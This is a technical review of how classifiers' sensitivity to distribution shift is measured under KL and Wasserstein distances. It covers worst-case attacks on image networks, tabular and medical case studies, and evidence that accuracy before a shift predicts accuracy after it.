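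Namkoong and colleagues worked out how bad this gets. They consider losses whose tail falls off like e^(−σ · loss), so that a larger σ means fewer large losses, with a second number α between 0.5 and 1 that describes the exact shape. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of their estimator shrinks like

n^(−1/2) if σ · y < 2α, and n^(−α/(σ · y)) otherwise

The rate changes when β reaches about half of σ, because beyond that point e^(β · loss) has infinite variance and averages no longer converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The paper also proves that no other estimator does better over this class of losses. The proof constructs two distributions that differ only in their far tails. A sample of size n is rarely enough to tell them apart, yet their stabilities differ by about the amount in the formula, so any estimator must be wrong by about that much for at least one of them.

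With an average loss of 1, σ = 1 and α close to 1, halving the error takes about 4 times as many examples when the threshold is twice the average, 16 times as many when it is four times the average, and 1,024 times as many when it is ten times the average. The last factor is the same as for Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions. Under KL, the unacceptable level of loss determines how many more examples are needed, as the dimension does under Wasserstein distance, but the analyst chooses the level of loss. Lighter tails make the problem worse for a given y because they make the examples that matter rarer.

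If the analyst doesn't know σ, and the class contains distributions with slightly different values of it, the error can't shrink faster than 1/ln(n). Losses with a fixed maximum, such as 0-1 loss, avoid these slow rates because e^(β · loss) is bounded. When effects are bounded and only the mix of people changes, the external-validity paper obtains the n^(−1/2) rate even if a machine-learning model must first estimate the effect for each kind of person. It recommends reporting the lower end of the confidence interval, because an overestimate makes a finding look more robust than it is.

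### Distances that allow both kinds of change

Several researchers have combined the two measures, since KL divergence can only reweight the sample's points and Wasserstein distance is a clumsy measure of changed proportions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit for each. It considers every distribution D″ within Wasserstein distance ε of the sample, and then every distribution D′ for which KL(D″||D′) is at most γ for at least one such D″. The first limit covers moved inputs, such as those an attacker has altered, and the second covers sampling error.

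They prove that the true distribution lies in this set, so that the true loss is at most the worst loss over the set, except with a probability of at most

e^(−γ · n) · (4/δ)^N

Here N is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible data, and δ shrinks with ε. The first factor falls exponentially with the sample size, and the loss doesn't need a limited slope, unlike in the bound by Li and colleagues. But the bound is informative only if γ is larger than N · ln(4/δ)/n, and N grows exponentially with the dimension.

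Liu and colleagues answer that real data have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, about 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 26 to 43 for the photographs of ImageNet. Even 13 looks like too many for the guarantee to be useful. Covering a 13-dimensional cube of side 1 with boxes that extend 0.1 from their centers in each direction takes 5^13, or 1.2 billion, boxes. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the KL budget γ would have to exceed 75,000, which would allow almost any shift. The calculation is rough, but the margin is large. The guarantee explains why using two budgets makes sense, but its numerical value is not useful for images.

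Blanchet and colleagues use one total instead of two budgets, with a price for each kind of change. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues had introduced the distance for training, and the later paper turns it into a measure of stability. Every data point starts with a weight of 1. A shift may move a point from z to z′ and change its weight to w, as long as the weights still average 1. The shift costs

θ₁ · average of w · c(z, z′) + θ₂ · average of (w · ln w − w + 1)

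where c is the squared distance between the inputs, and infinite if the labels differ. Because the weights average 1, the second average is the KL divergence of the reweighting. Stability at y is the lowest cost of a shift that raises the weighted average loss to y.

The dual again reduces the problem to a search for one number, h:

stability at y = max over h ≥ 0 of { h · y − θ₂ · ln E_P[ e^(G(z)/θ₂) ] }

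G(z) = max over z′ of { h · loss(z′) − θ₁ · c(z, z′) }

G(z) is the largest gain from moving the point z, after subtracting the penalty for the move. It comes from the Wasserstein dual, and the exponential average around it comes from the KL dual. In the worst shift, each point z moves to where G(z) is attained, and its weight then becomes proportional to e^(G(z)/θ₂).

If θ₁ is infinite, no point can move and G(z) is h · loss(z). With β = h/θ₂, the formula becomes θ₂ times the KL stability. If θ₂ is infinite, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving h · y minus the average of G(z). The result is θ₁ times the least average squared distance that raises the loss to y, which is the pure Wasserstein case.

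With 0-1 loss, G(z) is the larger of zero and h − θ₁ · m², where m is the example's margin. This is simple enough to work out by hand for the ten test examples used earlier for order-1 distance. One is misclassified, three have margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and six have a margin of 1. With both penalty weights set to 0.4, we can calculate the smallest shift that raises the error from 10% to 35%.

| Changes allowed | Cheapest shift | Cost |
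|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | Raise the weight of the misclassified example 3.5 times | 0.0908 |
| Moving only | Move the examples with margins 0.1 and 0.2 to the boundary, and half of the one with margin 0.4 | 0.0052 |
| Both | Move the same two, and a fifth of the one with margin 0.4; raise the weights of the three misclassified examples by 8% to 12% and lower the others by 4% | 0.0043 |

The combined cost is never higher than the cost of moving alone or reweighting alone, at the same unit costs, because a combined shift can still use only one of the two. Here a little reweighting replaces the moves with the highest cost. Blanchet and colleagues draw similar pictures for 200 points in a plane, where a mixed shift neither puts all the weight on a few points nor moves many points far.

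For a neural network, Blanchet and colleagues search for G(z) with repeated gradient steps. If the search misses the worst input, the estimated stability is too high, just as a margin estimate is too high when its search misses the worst input.

The weak point is the choice of θ₁ and θ₂, the coefficients on squared distance and KL divergence. To compare different mixtures of the two, Blanchet and colleagues hold 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, at 5 in their experiments, so the coefficient is 0.2 in each pure case. That rule doesn't determine which mixture is right. The ratio of the coefficients sets how much squared distance counts the same as one unit of KL divergence, so it also depends on the units of the inputs. If the inputs go from centimetres to millimetres, θ₁ has to fall a hundredfold to give the same stability. A low θ₁ suits someone who expects mostly faulty measurements, and a low θ₂ suits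 someone who expects a new mix of customers. The ranking of two classifiers can reverse between those settings, as it does for the narrow and the wide classifier.

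## Controlled experiments: shifts constructed to be the worst for a given classifier

Researchers can also look directly for the shift that most harms a trained classifier. They set a limit on the size of the shift, find the altered version of the test set within that limit on which the classifier does worst, and record the loss or error there. Exponential tilting gives the worst reweighting exactly under KL divergence, so no search is needed. The search is hard under Wasserstein distance because each input to a neural network can move in thousands of directions.

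Any shift that the search finds lies within the budget, so the error on it is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A better search may find a more harmful shift, which makes comparisons between classifiers less certain. If a search lowers network A's accuracy to 50% and network B's to 40%, B's worst-case accuracy is at most 40%, but A's could be even lower if the search worked badly on A. Some networks have gradients that are of little use to a search, and Le and colleagues warn that such networks can look more robust than they are. The usual precaution is to run several different searches and keep the lowest accuracy for each network.

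These experiments also can't show that the shift they construct will ever occur. The search picks the most harmful of a vast number of possible shifts, but the shift caused by a new camera or a new group of customers isn't chosen for the harm it does.

### Attacks that share one budget across a test set

Most attacks on image classifiers use the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, which sets the same limit on the change to every image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for order 2, which limits the root mean square of the changes across images. The attacker can then use small changes to get images near the decision boundary misclassified, and make larger changes to images further away. Other researchers had already used such distances to justify new training methods, but had tested the networks with attacks that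 limit every image equally.

Each step of the attack applies the worst small shift given by the gradient formula, then shrinks the moves if together they exceed the budget. Bai and colleagues run 50 steps. For the Wasserstein distance of order infinity with a limit on each pixel, the procedure becomes projected gradient descent, a standard attack.

The strength of the attack depends heavily on the loss that guides it. Cross-entropy tends to rise most steeply on images that the network already gets wrong, so an attack that follows it uses much of the budget on them without lowering accuracy any further. DLR, a margin loss, has a similar problem. It is the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign flipped. Bai and colleagues rectified DLR by setting it to zero for every misclassified image,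 so that the attack doesn't move those images.

They tested the attack on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. One set of tests measured the change to an image by the largest change to any pixel value, with a budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The other used Euclidean length, with a budget of 0.5, roughly the length of a change of 4/255 to a third of the pixel values. The order-infinity results come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

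| Average accuracy left by | Most altered pixel, 8/255 | Euclidean length, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, order infinity | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order-2 attack guided by cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Order-2 attack guided by DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Order-2 attack guided by rectified DLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

Every shift within 8/255 under order infinity is also within 8/255 under order 2, so accuracy under the true order-2 worst case is at most 57.7%. The 61.3% and 79.0% in the first column are therefore too high, because the search did not find the worst shift. An experimenter who had tried only those two losses, without the order-infinity result for comparison, could have concluded that the networks were robust.

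### Estimating the damage without an attack

Attacks on large networks are slow, so Bai and colleagues also derived an estimate that needs only gradients. Let A be the accuracy without a shift, C the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. The average loss over all images is V = A · C + (1 − A) · W, so A = (W − V)/(W − C).

After an attack that lowers accuracy to A′, the average loss is about A′ · C + (1 − A′) · W, provided that the shift is small enough to leave C and W almost unchanged. No attack of size d can raise the average loss by more than the worst-case rise, and the gradient formula puts that at about d · G, where G is the q-norm of the gradient. Combining these gives

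A′/A ≥ (W − V − d · G)/(W − V), approximately, for small d

For example, suppose the average loss is 0.4 overall and 1.6 on the misclassified images, and the gradient formula predicts a rise of 0.3. The network then keeps at least (1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3)/(1.6 − 0.4) = 75% of its accuracy, so an accuracy of 90% falls to 67.5% at worst.

For the largest networks tested, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds on 100 images, while the lower-bound estimate of accuracy under attack took 1.5 seconds. The estimate is reliable for small budgets, such as 2/255 under order infinity. At 8/255, the budget used in most published comparisons, it exceeded some networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is not a valid lower bound there. Under order 2, the gap between this estimate and the corresponding upper estimate also varied a lot between networks.

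### Moving part of an image's weight

An order-2 budget limits the average squared distance moved, so an attacker may move part of an image's probability across the decision boundary and leave the rest in place. The 2023 method of Bai and colleagues doesn't use this option and moves each image as a whole to a single altered copy. When the moves exceed the budget, the method shrinks them all by the same factor, so images too far from the boundary to flip still use up budget.

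Le and colleagues split the attack into two stages:

1. For each image, look for altered copies that the network misclassifies. When the search finds one, halve the interval between it and the original 12 times to land just across the decision boundary, and so keep the distance as small as possible.
2. Distribute the probability over the originals and the altered copies so that the error rate is as high as the budget allows. This is the knapsack calculation that Ho-Nguyen and Wright use for exact margins, with estimated margins in their place.

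The experiments covered 18 networks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs). The table gives the accuracy of five of these networks under attack. The order-1 and order-infinity columns show the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks produced.

| Network | No shift | Order infinity | Order 2, Bai and colleagues | Order 2, Le and colleagues | Order 1 |
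|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with 94 layers | 93.7% | 73.8% | 58.7% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 18 layers | 84.6% | 56.0% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet with 18 layers | 65.5% | 27.9% | 14.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet with 18 layers | 52.9% | 25.7% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

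At order 2, the new search found the most harmful shift on 17 of the 18 networks. On the remaining one, the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, every method reduced accuracy to zero. For the 94-layer network, the two order-2 columns differ by 16 percentage points, of which 12 come from distributing the probability optimally while keeping the 2023 search and 4 come from the better search. At order infinity there is no budget to share, and an existing method, the minimum-margin attack, usually did better than the new search.

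Under order 1, the budget of 8/255 is an average over the whole test set, so some images can change by more than that. The worst order-1 shift for the 94-layer network moves 65% of the images from correctly to incorrectly classified, which lowers its accuracy to 28.5%. If the shift uses the whole budget, those images change by 12/255 on average, 1.5 times the limit in the equal-limit attack. That is still a modest change to a photograph, so the drop in accuracy isn't mainly the result of a few absurdly distorted images, as the worst case for cross-entropy under order 1 can be.

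Which network looks better also depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance, as the theory predicts. At order infinity, a CIFAR-10 network with 82 layers has 71.7% accuracy and one with 28 layers has 65.8%. The smaller network is slightly ahead at order 2, with 40.8% against 39.5%, and at order 1, with 27.7% against 25.7%. These figures are upper limits on accuracy, so a better search for the worst shift could change the two closer comparisons. The order probably matters because the 82-layer network has fewer images within 8/255 of the boundary, but when more images are counted, the smaller network's are somewhat further away on average.

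### When worst-case loss ranks classifiers the wrong way round

Most theory and training methods use cross-entropy or another smooth loss in place of the error rate. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about how misleading this substitution can be. Both hold for Wasserstein distance of every order, with labels fixed.

The first theorem gives the condition under which ranking classifiers by worst-case loss matches ranking them by worst-case error for every data set, budget and pair of classifiers. For each label, the loss must have one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones. The value for correct answers may differ between labels, but the gap between the two values may not. Any loss that rewards confidence fails the condition, including cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the rectified DLR loss that guides the attack of Bai and colleagues.

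An example without any shift shows why. Suppose classifier 1 is right on 99 examples out of 100, giving the true label a probability of 0.99 each time, and narrowly wrong on the last, where it gives the true label 0.45. Classifier 2 is right on all 100 but gives the true label only 0.55 each time. The average cross-entropy is 0.018 for classifier 1 and 0.598 for classifier 2, although only classifier 1 makes a mistake. The proof extends this to shifted data by placing the examples very far apart and making each classifier's output constant in a wide region around each example. A shift within the budget then has almost no effect, so the worst-case figures are almost the same as the ordinary ones, and classifier 1 still has the lower cross-entropy but the higher error rate.

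The second theorem shows that, for cross-entropy and similar losses and for any budget, one classifier can have a lower worst-case loss than another on the same data even though its worst-case error is arbitrarily close to 100% and the other's is zero.

A small version of the construction for Wasserstein distance of order 1 uses a budget of 0.1 and a reference distribution with all its mass at a single input. Classifier 1 gives the true label a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at a point 0.105 away, where it gives 0.49 and is therefore wrong. The budget is enough to move 95% of the mass to that point. Classifier 2 gives the true label a probability of 0.505 everywhere, so it is never wrong.

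| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 95% | 0% |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.678 | 0.683 |

Choosing by worst-case cross-entropy would select the classifier that fails almost completely under a shift of 0.1. The construction uses one classifier that is highly confident nearly everywhere but narrowly wrong at one point, and another that is barely right everywhere. No one would deliberately train either of them, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that reversals are common.

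Le and colleagues looked for reversals among networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found a pair in which one network had higher worst-case accuracy but also higher worst-case cross-entropy than the other, at every order they tried. They then built more extreme cases from single images. In each case, one network misclassified the image, while the other correctly classified the image and every altered copy the search found. The network that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy.

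With ten classes, an ordinary network can have a higher cross-entropy loss on an example it classifies correctly than on one it gets wrong. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.3 and each other label less than that, it is right with a loss of 1.20. If it gives the true label 0.45 and another label 0.5, it is wrong with a loss of 0.80.

The experiment shows that real networks can disagree in this way, but the researchers chose the pairs because they disagreed, so it doesn't measure how often a random pair would. Until someone measures that, a low sensitivity of cross-entropy under Wasserstein distance is weak evidence of a robust error rate. Consistent with this, the researchers' own attack uses smooth losses to guide the search for altered images, where gradients help, but counts errors when it distributes the probability.

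### Income, insurance and COVID-19 deaths

Moving inputs is a natural way to model shifts in images, but records of people can change both in their values and in the mix of people they cover. Blanchet and colleagues used three sets of such records to test their combined measure, which has separate penalties for moving data points and for reweighting them. The first task is to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year, from 76 features in a national survey. The second is to predict whether a Californian under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance, from 42 features. The third is to predict whether a COVID-19 patient died, from 29 features of 6,882 patients recorded in Brazil between February and May 2020.

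For each task they trained a small neural network, with 16 hidden units, in three ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after each input has moved to where its loss, minus a penalty on the squared distance moved, is highest. Tilted training minimises

t · ln E_P[ e^(loss/t) ]

which gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and more so the smaller t is. They chose the penalty and t from ten values each, by accuracy on unshifted validation data.

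They then measured how large a shift was needed to raise each network's average cross-entropy to 3.0. Both robust methods were much more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training was the more stable of the two when moving points added little to the measured size of the shift, and tilted training was more stable when reweighting points added little. The pattern was similar on all three data sets.

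Much of this follows from the formulas. Adversarial training minimises the Wasserstein dual with its penalty fixed in advance, and tilted training minimises the expression that determines fragility under KL divergence. Each method thus trains on nearly the quantity that its end of the test measures, so its advantage there is expected. The result is more useful as a warning that an engineer who checks a network against only one kind of shift could miss its weakness against the other. Blanchet and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, by Gokhale and colleagues in 2022 and by Zou and Liu in 2023, in which models that coped well with a changed mix of cases were still vulnerable to altered inputs.

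The threshold of 3.0 is extreme. A two-label classifier that always answers 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while a loss of 3.0 corresponds to giving the true label a probability of only 5%. So the test measures how far the data must shift before the network is, on average, confidently wrong, and people would stop using it long before that point. The ranking might be the same at a threshold of 0.8, but this experiment doesn't test that.

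An extreme threshold also makes estimates under reweighting noisier, because they rest on a few high-loss examples. Blanchet and colleagues found that results varied more between runs as they raised the penalty for moving points. The variation was small when they held the evaluation data fixed, so most of it came from which examples were sampled.

### Letting one feature move at a time

The same measure can show which feature leaves a classifier most vulnerable to shift. The user gives every feature but one an infinite moving cost, computes the stability, and repeats this for each feature. Low stability means that small changes in the feature can greatly harm the classifier's performance. Blanchet and colleagues did this for a logistic regression and a neural network on each task, measuring loss by error rate instead of cross-entropy. They set the target error rate to 40% and the penalties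 to 1.0 for moving and 0.25 for reweighting.

On the income data, the neural network was 82% accurate and the other classifier 83%. An indicator of whether the person is American Indian was among the five most sensitive features for both. The neural network was 72% accurate on the racial group where it did worst.

The experimenters then used the finding to guide retraining. One version of adversarial training let all the racial features move, and a targeted version let only the American Indian indicator move. On 5,000 new records, the targeted version had by far the best accuracy for the worst-off racial group. On the insurance data, both classifiers were again sensitive to the same indicator, and targeted training again improved the worst group's accuracy most. Testing on new records was good practice because the experimenters had used the evaluation set to choose the feature.

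There are still reasons to be cautious about the racial result. The indicator is either 0 or 1, but the shift can move it to any value in between while leaving the other racial indicators unchanged, so the worst shift doesn't describe a population the classifier could meet. A small group also gives a classifier few examples for learning the weight on that group's indicator, so the weight may be large partly by chance. Finally, the accuracy of the worst of several groups is noisy. If that group had 50 people among the 5,000, an observed accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and picking the lowest group makes a low figure more likely even if every group has the same true accuracy.

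The scores also partly reflect accuracy. Every calculation allows reweighting, so no feature can score higher than the weighted KL divergence needed to reach 40% error by reweighting alone. For a classifier with 18% error, this maximum is 0.25 × 0.132 = 0.033, and a feature that the classifier ignores has exactly this score. On the insurance data, the neural network was right 71% of the time and the logistic regression 67%, and the neural network was also less sensitive to its features. By the same formula, the neural network's maximum score is about two and a half times as high, because its 29% error is further from 40% than the logistic regression's 33%. Some of its apparent robustness therefore comes from its higher accuracy.

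On the COVID-19 data, both classifiers were very sensitive to age. Blanchet and colleagues found that the logistic regression had high accuracy but a low macro F1 score for patients under 40 and for those 70 or over. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so it is low when a classifier rarely identifies one of them. If 95% of young patients survive, a classifier that predicts survival for all of them has an accuracy of 95% and a macro F1 of 0.49. The logistic regression did nearly this, predicting survival for the young and death for the old, largely regardless of their symptoms. Training a separate logistic regression for each age group substantially raised macro F1 for the youngest and oldest patients.

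The feature scores helped the researchers decide where to look, but they aren't evidence of a defect by themselves. Age is a strong predictor of death from COVID-19, and any classifier that makes good use of an informative feature will be sensitive to it. The breakdown by age group showed the problem, and anyone could have made it without a measure of stability. Si and colleagues, whom Blanchet and colleagues cite, had already used a similar calculation of margins in 2021 to test whether a classifier treats groups equally.

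### Confident mistakes in medical diagnosis

Cui and colleagues designed their Fragility Index, which measures the fragility of a classifier's ranking errors, for cases where a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one. For tasks with more than two classes, they average the index over all ordered pairs of classes, weighting each pair equally, so that good performance on a common disease can't hide bad performance on a rare one.

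The index is hard to minimise during training, so the training method instead minimises the fragility of an ordinary loss, which provably bounds the index. On real medical-diagnosis data, classifiers trained this way predicted about as well as the alternatives and generally had a lower index. For neural networks, the method adds a penalty derived from the index to the usual training objective. On medical images, networks trained with this penalty outperformed ordinary ones with the same weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

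A lower index is weak evidence when the classifier was trained to lower it. Stronger evidence comes from a simulation in which doctors and a classifier share the work of diagnosis. Classifiers trained for low fragility had lower average operating costs in it than ordinarily trained classifiers and the others compared. Cui and colleagues also derive conditions under which a lower index goes with a lower expected cost.

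A made-up rule for sharing the work shows why conditions are necessary. The two classifiers in the toy example are each right on three of the four patients. Their confidence in the four answers is as follows.

| | Right answers | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Classifier B | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |

A has the lower fragility. Suppose a doctor reviews every answer below some confidence threshold, each review costs 1, and each mistake that reaches a patient costs 10. At a threshold of 0.75, the doctor reviews two of A's answers and catches its mistake, for a cost of 2, but reviews only one of B's and misses its mistake, for a cost of 11. At 0.65, both mistakes get through and each classifier costs 11. At 0.85, the doctor catches both mistakes but reviews three of A's answers and only two of B's, so B costs less even though it is more fragile.

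Low fragility helps most when the confidence threshold for review falls between the confidence levels of hesitant and confident mistakes. Hospitals that review almost everything or almost nothing would gain less from it. The simulated savings also depend on how the researchers modelled the workflow, so a trial with actual doctors would be more convincing.

### How much depends on the settings

In most of these experiments, the researchers who proposed a measure or an attack also chose the distance, budget and threshold for testing it. Some choices follow custom, such as the budget of 8/255 that Le and colleagues use for orders 1 and 2, which is the standard setting for equal-limit attacks on CIFAR-10. For any fixed budget, worst-case accuracy can only fall as the order falls. The drop from column to column in their results therefore isn't evidence that the networks are more brittle than order-infinity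 tests suggested, though the steepness of the drop is informative.

A budget can also be too large to show which of two classifiers is more robust, because both may have zero accuracy. At order 1, the 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have zero accuracy, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has zero accuracy at every order. Measuring stability avoids this problem, since one network may need a much larger shift than the other to reach the same error rate. Bai and colleagues tested their estimate for order 2 with much smaller budgets, down to 1/510, at which even the strongest order-2 attack left most networks with most of their accuracy.

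The dependence of Wasserstein distance on units matters most for the tabular data. Recording age in years instead of standard deviations of, say, 15 years would multiply the squared distance for any change in age by 225, which could take age out of the five most sensitive features in the COVID-19 data. A 0-to-1 indicator has no units, but its sensitivity score still depends on how a change from 0 to 1 compares with changes in the other features, and on the ratio of 1.0 to 0.25 between moving and reweighting.

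## Tests on real data: do less sensitive classifiers hold up?

The researchers designed the shifts in the controlled experiments, so a fairer test uses a naturally occurring shift. An analyst trains several classifiers on the same data, measures each one's sensitivity using only data from the original source, and then tests them on data from a later year or another place. If the sensitivity measure is useful, the classifiers with lower measured sensitivity should do better on the new data.

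"Doing better" after a shift can mean losing less accuracy or having higher accuracy on the new data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes one classifier that falls from 80% accuracy to 75% after a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Both face the same new data, so the distance is the same and the observed ratio ranks them by their drops, 5 points and 14. The first classifier is less sensitive, even though the second is more accurate on the new data. A test should therefore also check whether the sensitivity score predicts anything that accuracy on the original data doesn't.

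### The health-survey study

Namkoong and colleagues applied this design to the records of low-income people in the US National Health Interview Survey. Their classifiers predicted whether a person had visited a doctor's office in the two weeks before the interview. They used logistic regression, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and LightGBM, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

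They trained on 80% of the 2015 records and used another 10% to calibrate the probabilities. They used half of the remaining records for the second model, which predicts each classifier's errors from ten chosen variables, and the other half to compute the stability. The unacceptable error rate was about 44%, roughly three times LightGBM's test error.

| Classifier | Test error in 2015 | KL stability at 44% error | Accuracy in the years to 2018 |
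|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 | Fell substantially |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | Stayed stable |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | Stayed stable |

LightGBM, the most accurate classifier in 2015, had the lowest stability and did worst later. It also had the lowest stability at every other threshold Namkoong and colleagues tried, from 28% to 50%. Its AUC fell too, so a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" can't be the whole explanation. They traced the decline to one variable, the number of home visits by health professionals. Its distribution changed a lot after 2015, and LightGBM relied on it too heavily. LightGBM's predicted probabilities changed drastically from year to year, while those of the other two classifiers changed less.

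This is the best direct evidence that a sensitivity score can reveal a weakness that test error doesn't show. But it covers only three classifiers on one survey, and a random ranking would put the right classifier last a third of the time. The sizes of the scores were also misleading. The random forest scored 0.07 above LightGBM and 0.26 below logistic regression, yet it later performed like logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

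Much of the success came from letting only chosen variables shift. If any reweighting of people is allowed, the formula for error rates gives a stability of 0.244 for LightGBM, 0.240 for logistic regression and 0.234 for the random forest. This ranking matches their test accuracy and puts the wrong classifier first. The ten chosen variables included the number of home visits. If it had been left out, the calculation would have assumed that its distribution, given the other variables, stays the same.

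LightGBM again came last when the researchers used a longer list of variables that also included home visits. But it looked much more stable than logistic regression when they averaged cross-entropy over the worst-off share of people, with no restriction on which people. The worst-case cross-entropy under KL divergence was also a poor guide. Both measures worked when applied instead to the average error given the chosen variables. The researchers don't yet have a principled way to choose the variables.

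Their other test compares rules for scheduling jobs in a queue under simulated shifts. A simple rule had a slightly higher average cost than a neural network (1,904 against 1,869) but also slightly higher stability (0.236 against 0.225). The simple rule was more robust when the researchers changed the arrival and service rates in five ways. They warn that stability is less informative when the actual change doesn't resemble the worst case.

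The sepsis study adds one case in which a worst-case estimate matched the accuracy at a second hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that in any such check, if nobody can fully describe how the two data sets differ, success on the second supports only limited conclusions about a third.

### Accuracy on the original data as a rival predictor

There is a lot of evidence in image classification that the more accurate classifier usually stays ahead after a shift, so an engineer might reasonably ask why a sensitivity score is needed. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. One shifted test set, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs gathered by repeating the original procedure. Every network did worse on it, but original accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly. For the 78 networks without special training for robustness, a straight-line fit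 had an r² of 1.00, after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. On three other shifted test sets, r² was 0.95, 0.95 and 0.83.

They call the distance above this line effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts from original accuracy

A network on the line scores zero, however large its drop in accuracy. Special training methods, including training against attacks, mostly left networks close to the line. Training on far more images raised some networks' scores by one or two points, but one network trained on 300 million images ended up 0.23 points below the line.

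Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. These are some of their results:

| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
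| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, longer training, more data and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

A version of the two-class example shows how such a line can arise. Let the classes have centres +μ and −μ in many dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, and let a classifier answer by the sign of w · x. Its accuracy is Φ( w · μ / (σ|w|) ), where |w| is the length of the weight vector. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the classes by a and the noise by g. The accuracy becomes

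Φ( (a/g) · w · μ / (σ|w|) )

The shift multiplies the quantity inside Φ by the same factor for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line if both axes use the inverse of Φ as their scale. With a = 0.8 and g = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 94.5%, one with 84.1% falls to 78.8%, and one with 69.1% falls to 65.5%. The ranking by accuracy doesn't change, but the drops are 3.2, 5.3 and 3.6 points. By the observed ratio, the worst of the three would therefore seem less sensitive than the middle one, although they differ only in accuracy.

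Miller and colleagues propose a Gaussian model of this kind as a possible explanation. In the model, the classifiers no longer fall on a line if the noise grows by a larger factor in some directions than in others, because they put different weights on those directions. Miller and colleagues find that this helps explain why adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images weakens the correlation.

On tabular data, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between original and shifted accuracy across all its models and tasks, though part of this may only reflect that some tasks are easier than others. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but only by lowering the original accuracy. They would count as less sensitive by the observed ratio, although they were no better on the new data.

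The health-survey result shows that one trained classifier depended too much on one variable. It is not a reason to avoid LightGBM in general, because no method in TableShift consistently beat three standard decision-tree packages, including LightGBM. For classifiers that lie on the line, a sensitivity score adds no information beyond accuracy. It is useful when classifiers with similar accuracy later diverge, as in the health survey.

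### From small perturbations to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to attacks that can change every image by up to the same amount carries over to natural shifts. Among the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness under attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For average accuracy under artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, the correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

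No single corruption or attack consistently predicted natural robustness. Some, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly than others with performance on newly collected test sets. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained little effective robustness on those sets, so the correlation may not be causal.

Robustness to attacks did carry over to a natural shift made of small changes. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the frame it handled worst in each set of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Networks trained against attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line on one such test and 4.9 points above it on another. In absolute terms, though, ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training, because training against attacks had already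 lowered their accuracy so much.

This fits the theory, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, the kind of shift a Wasserstein distance between pixel values describes. A new photograph of another dog in another garden may be far in pixels from every training image, so the loss close to the training images matters little. But the attack results don't cover every measure in the earlier sections. The attacks allowed the same maximum change to each image, and at the time Taori and colleagues knew of no ImageNet networks trained by distributionally robust optimisation that they could test.

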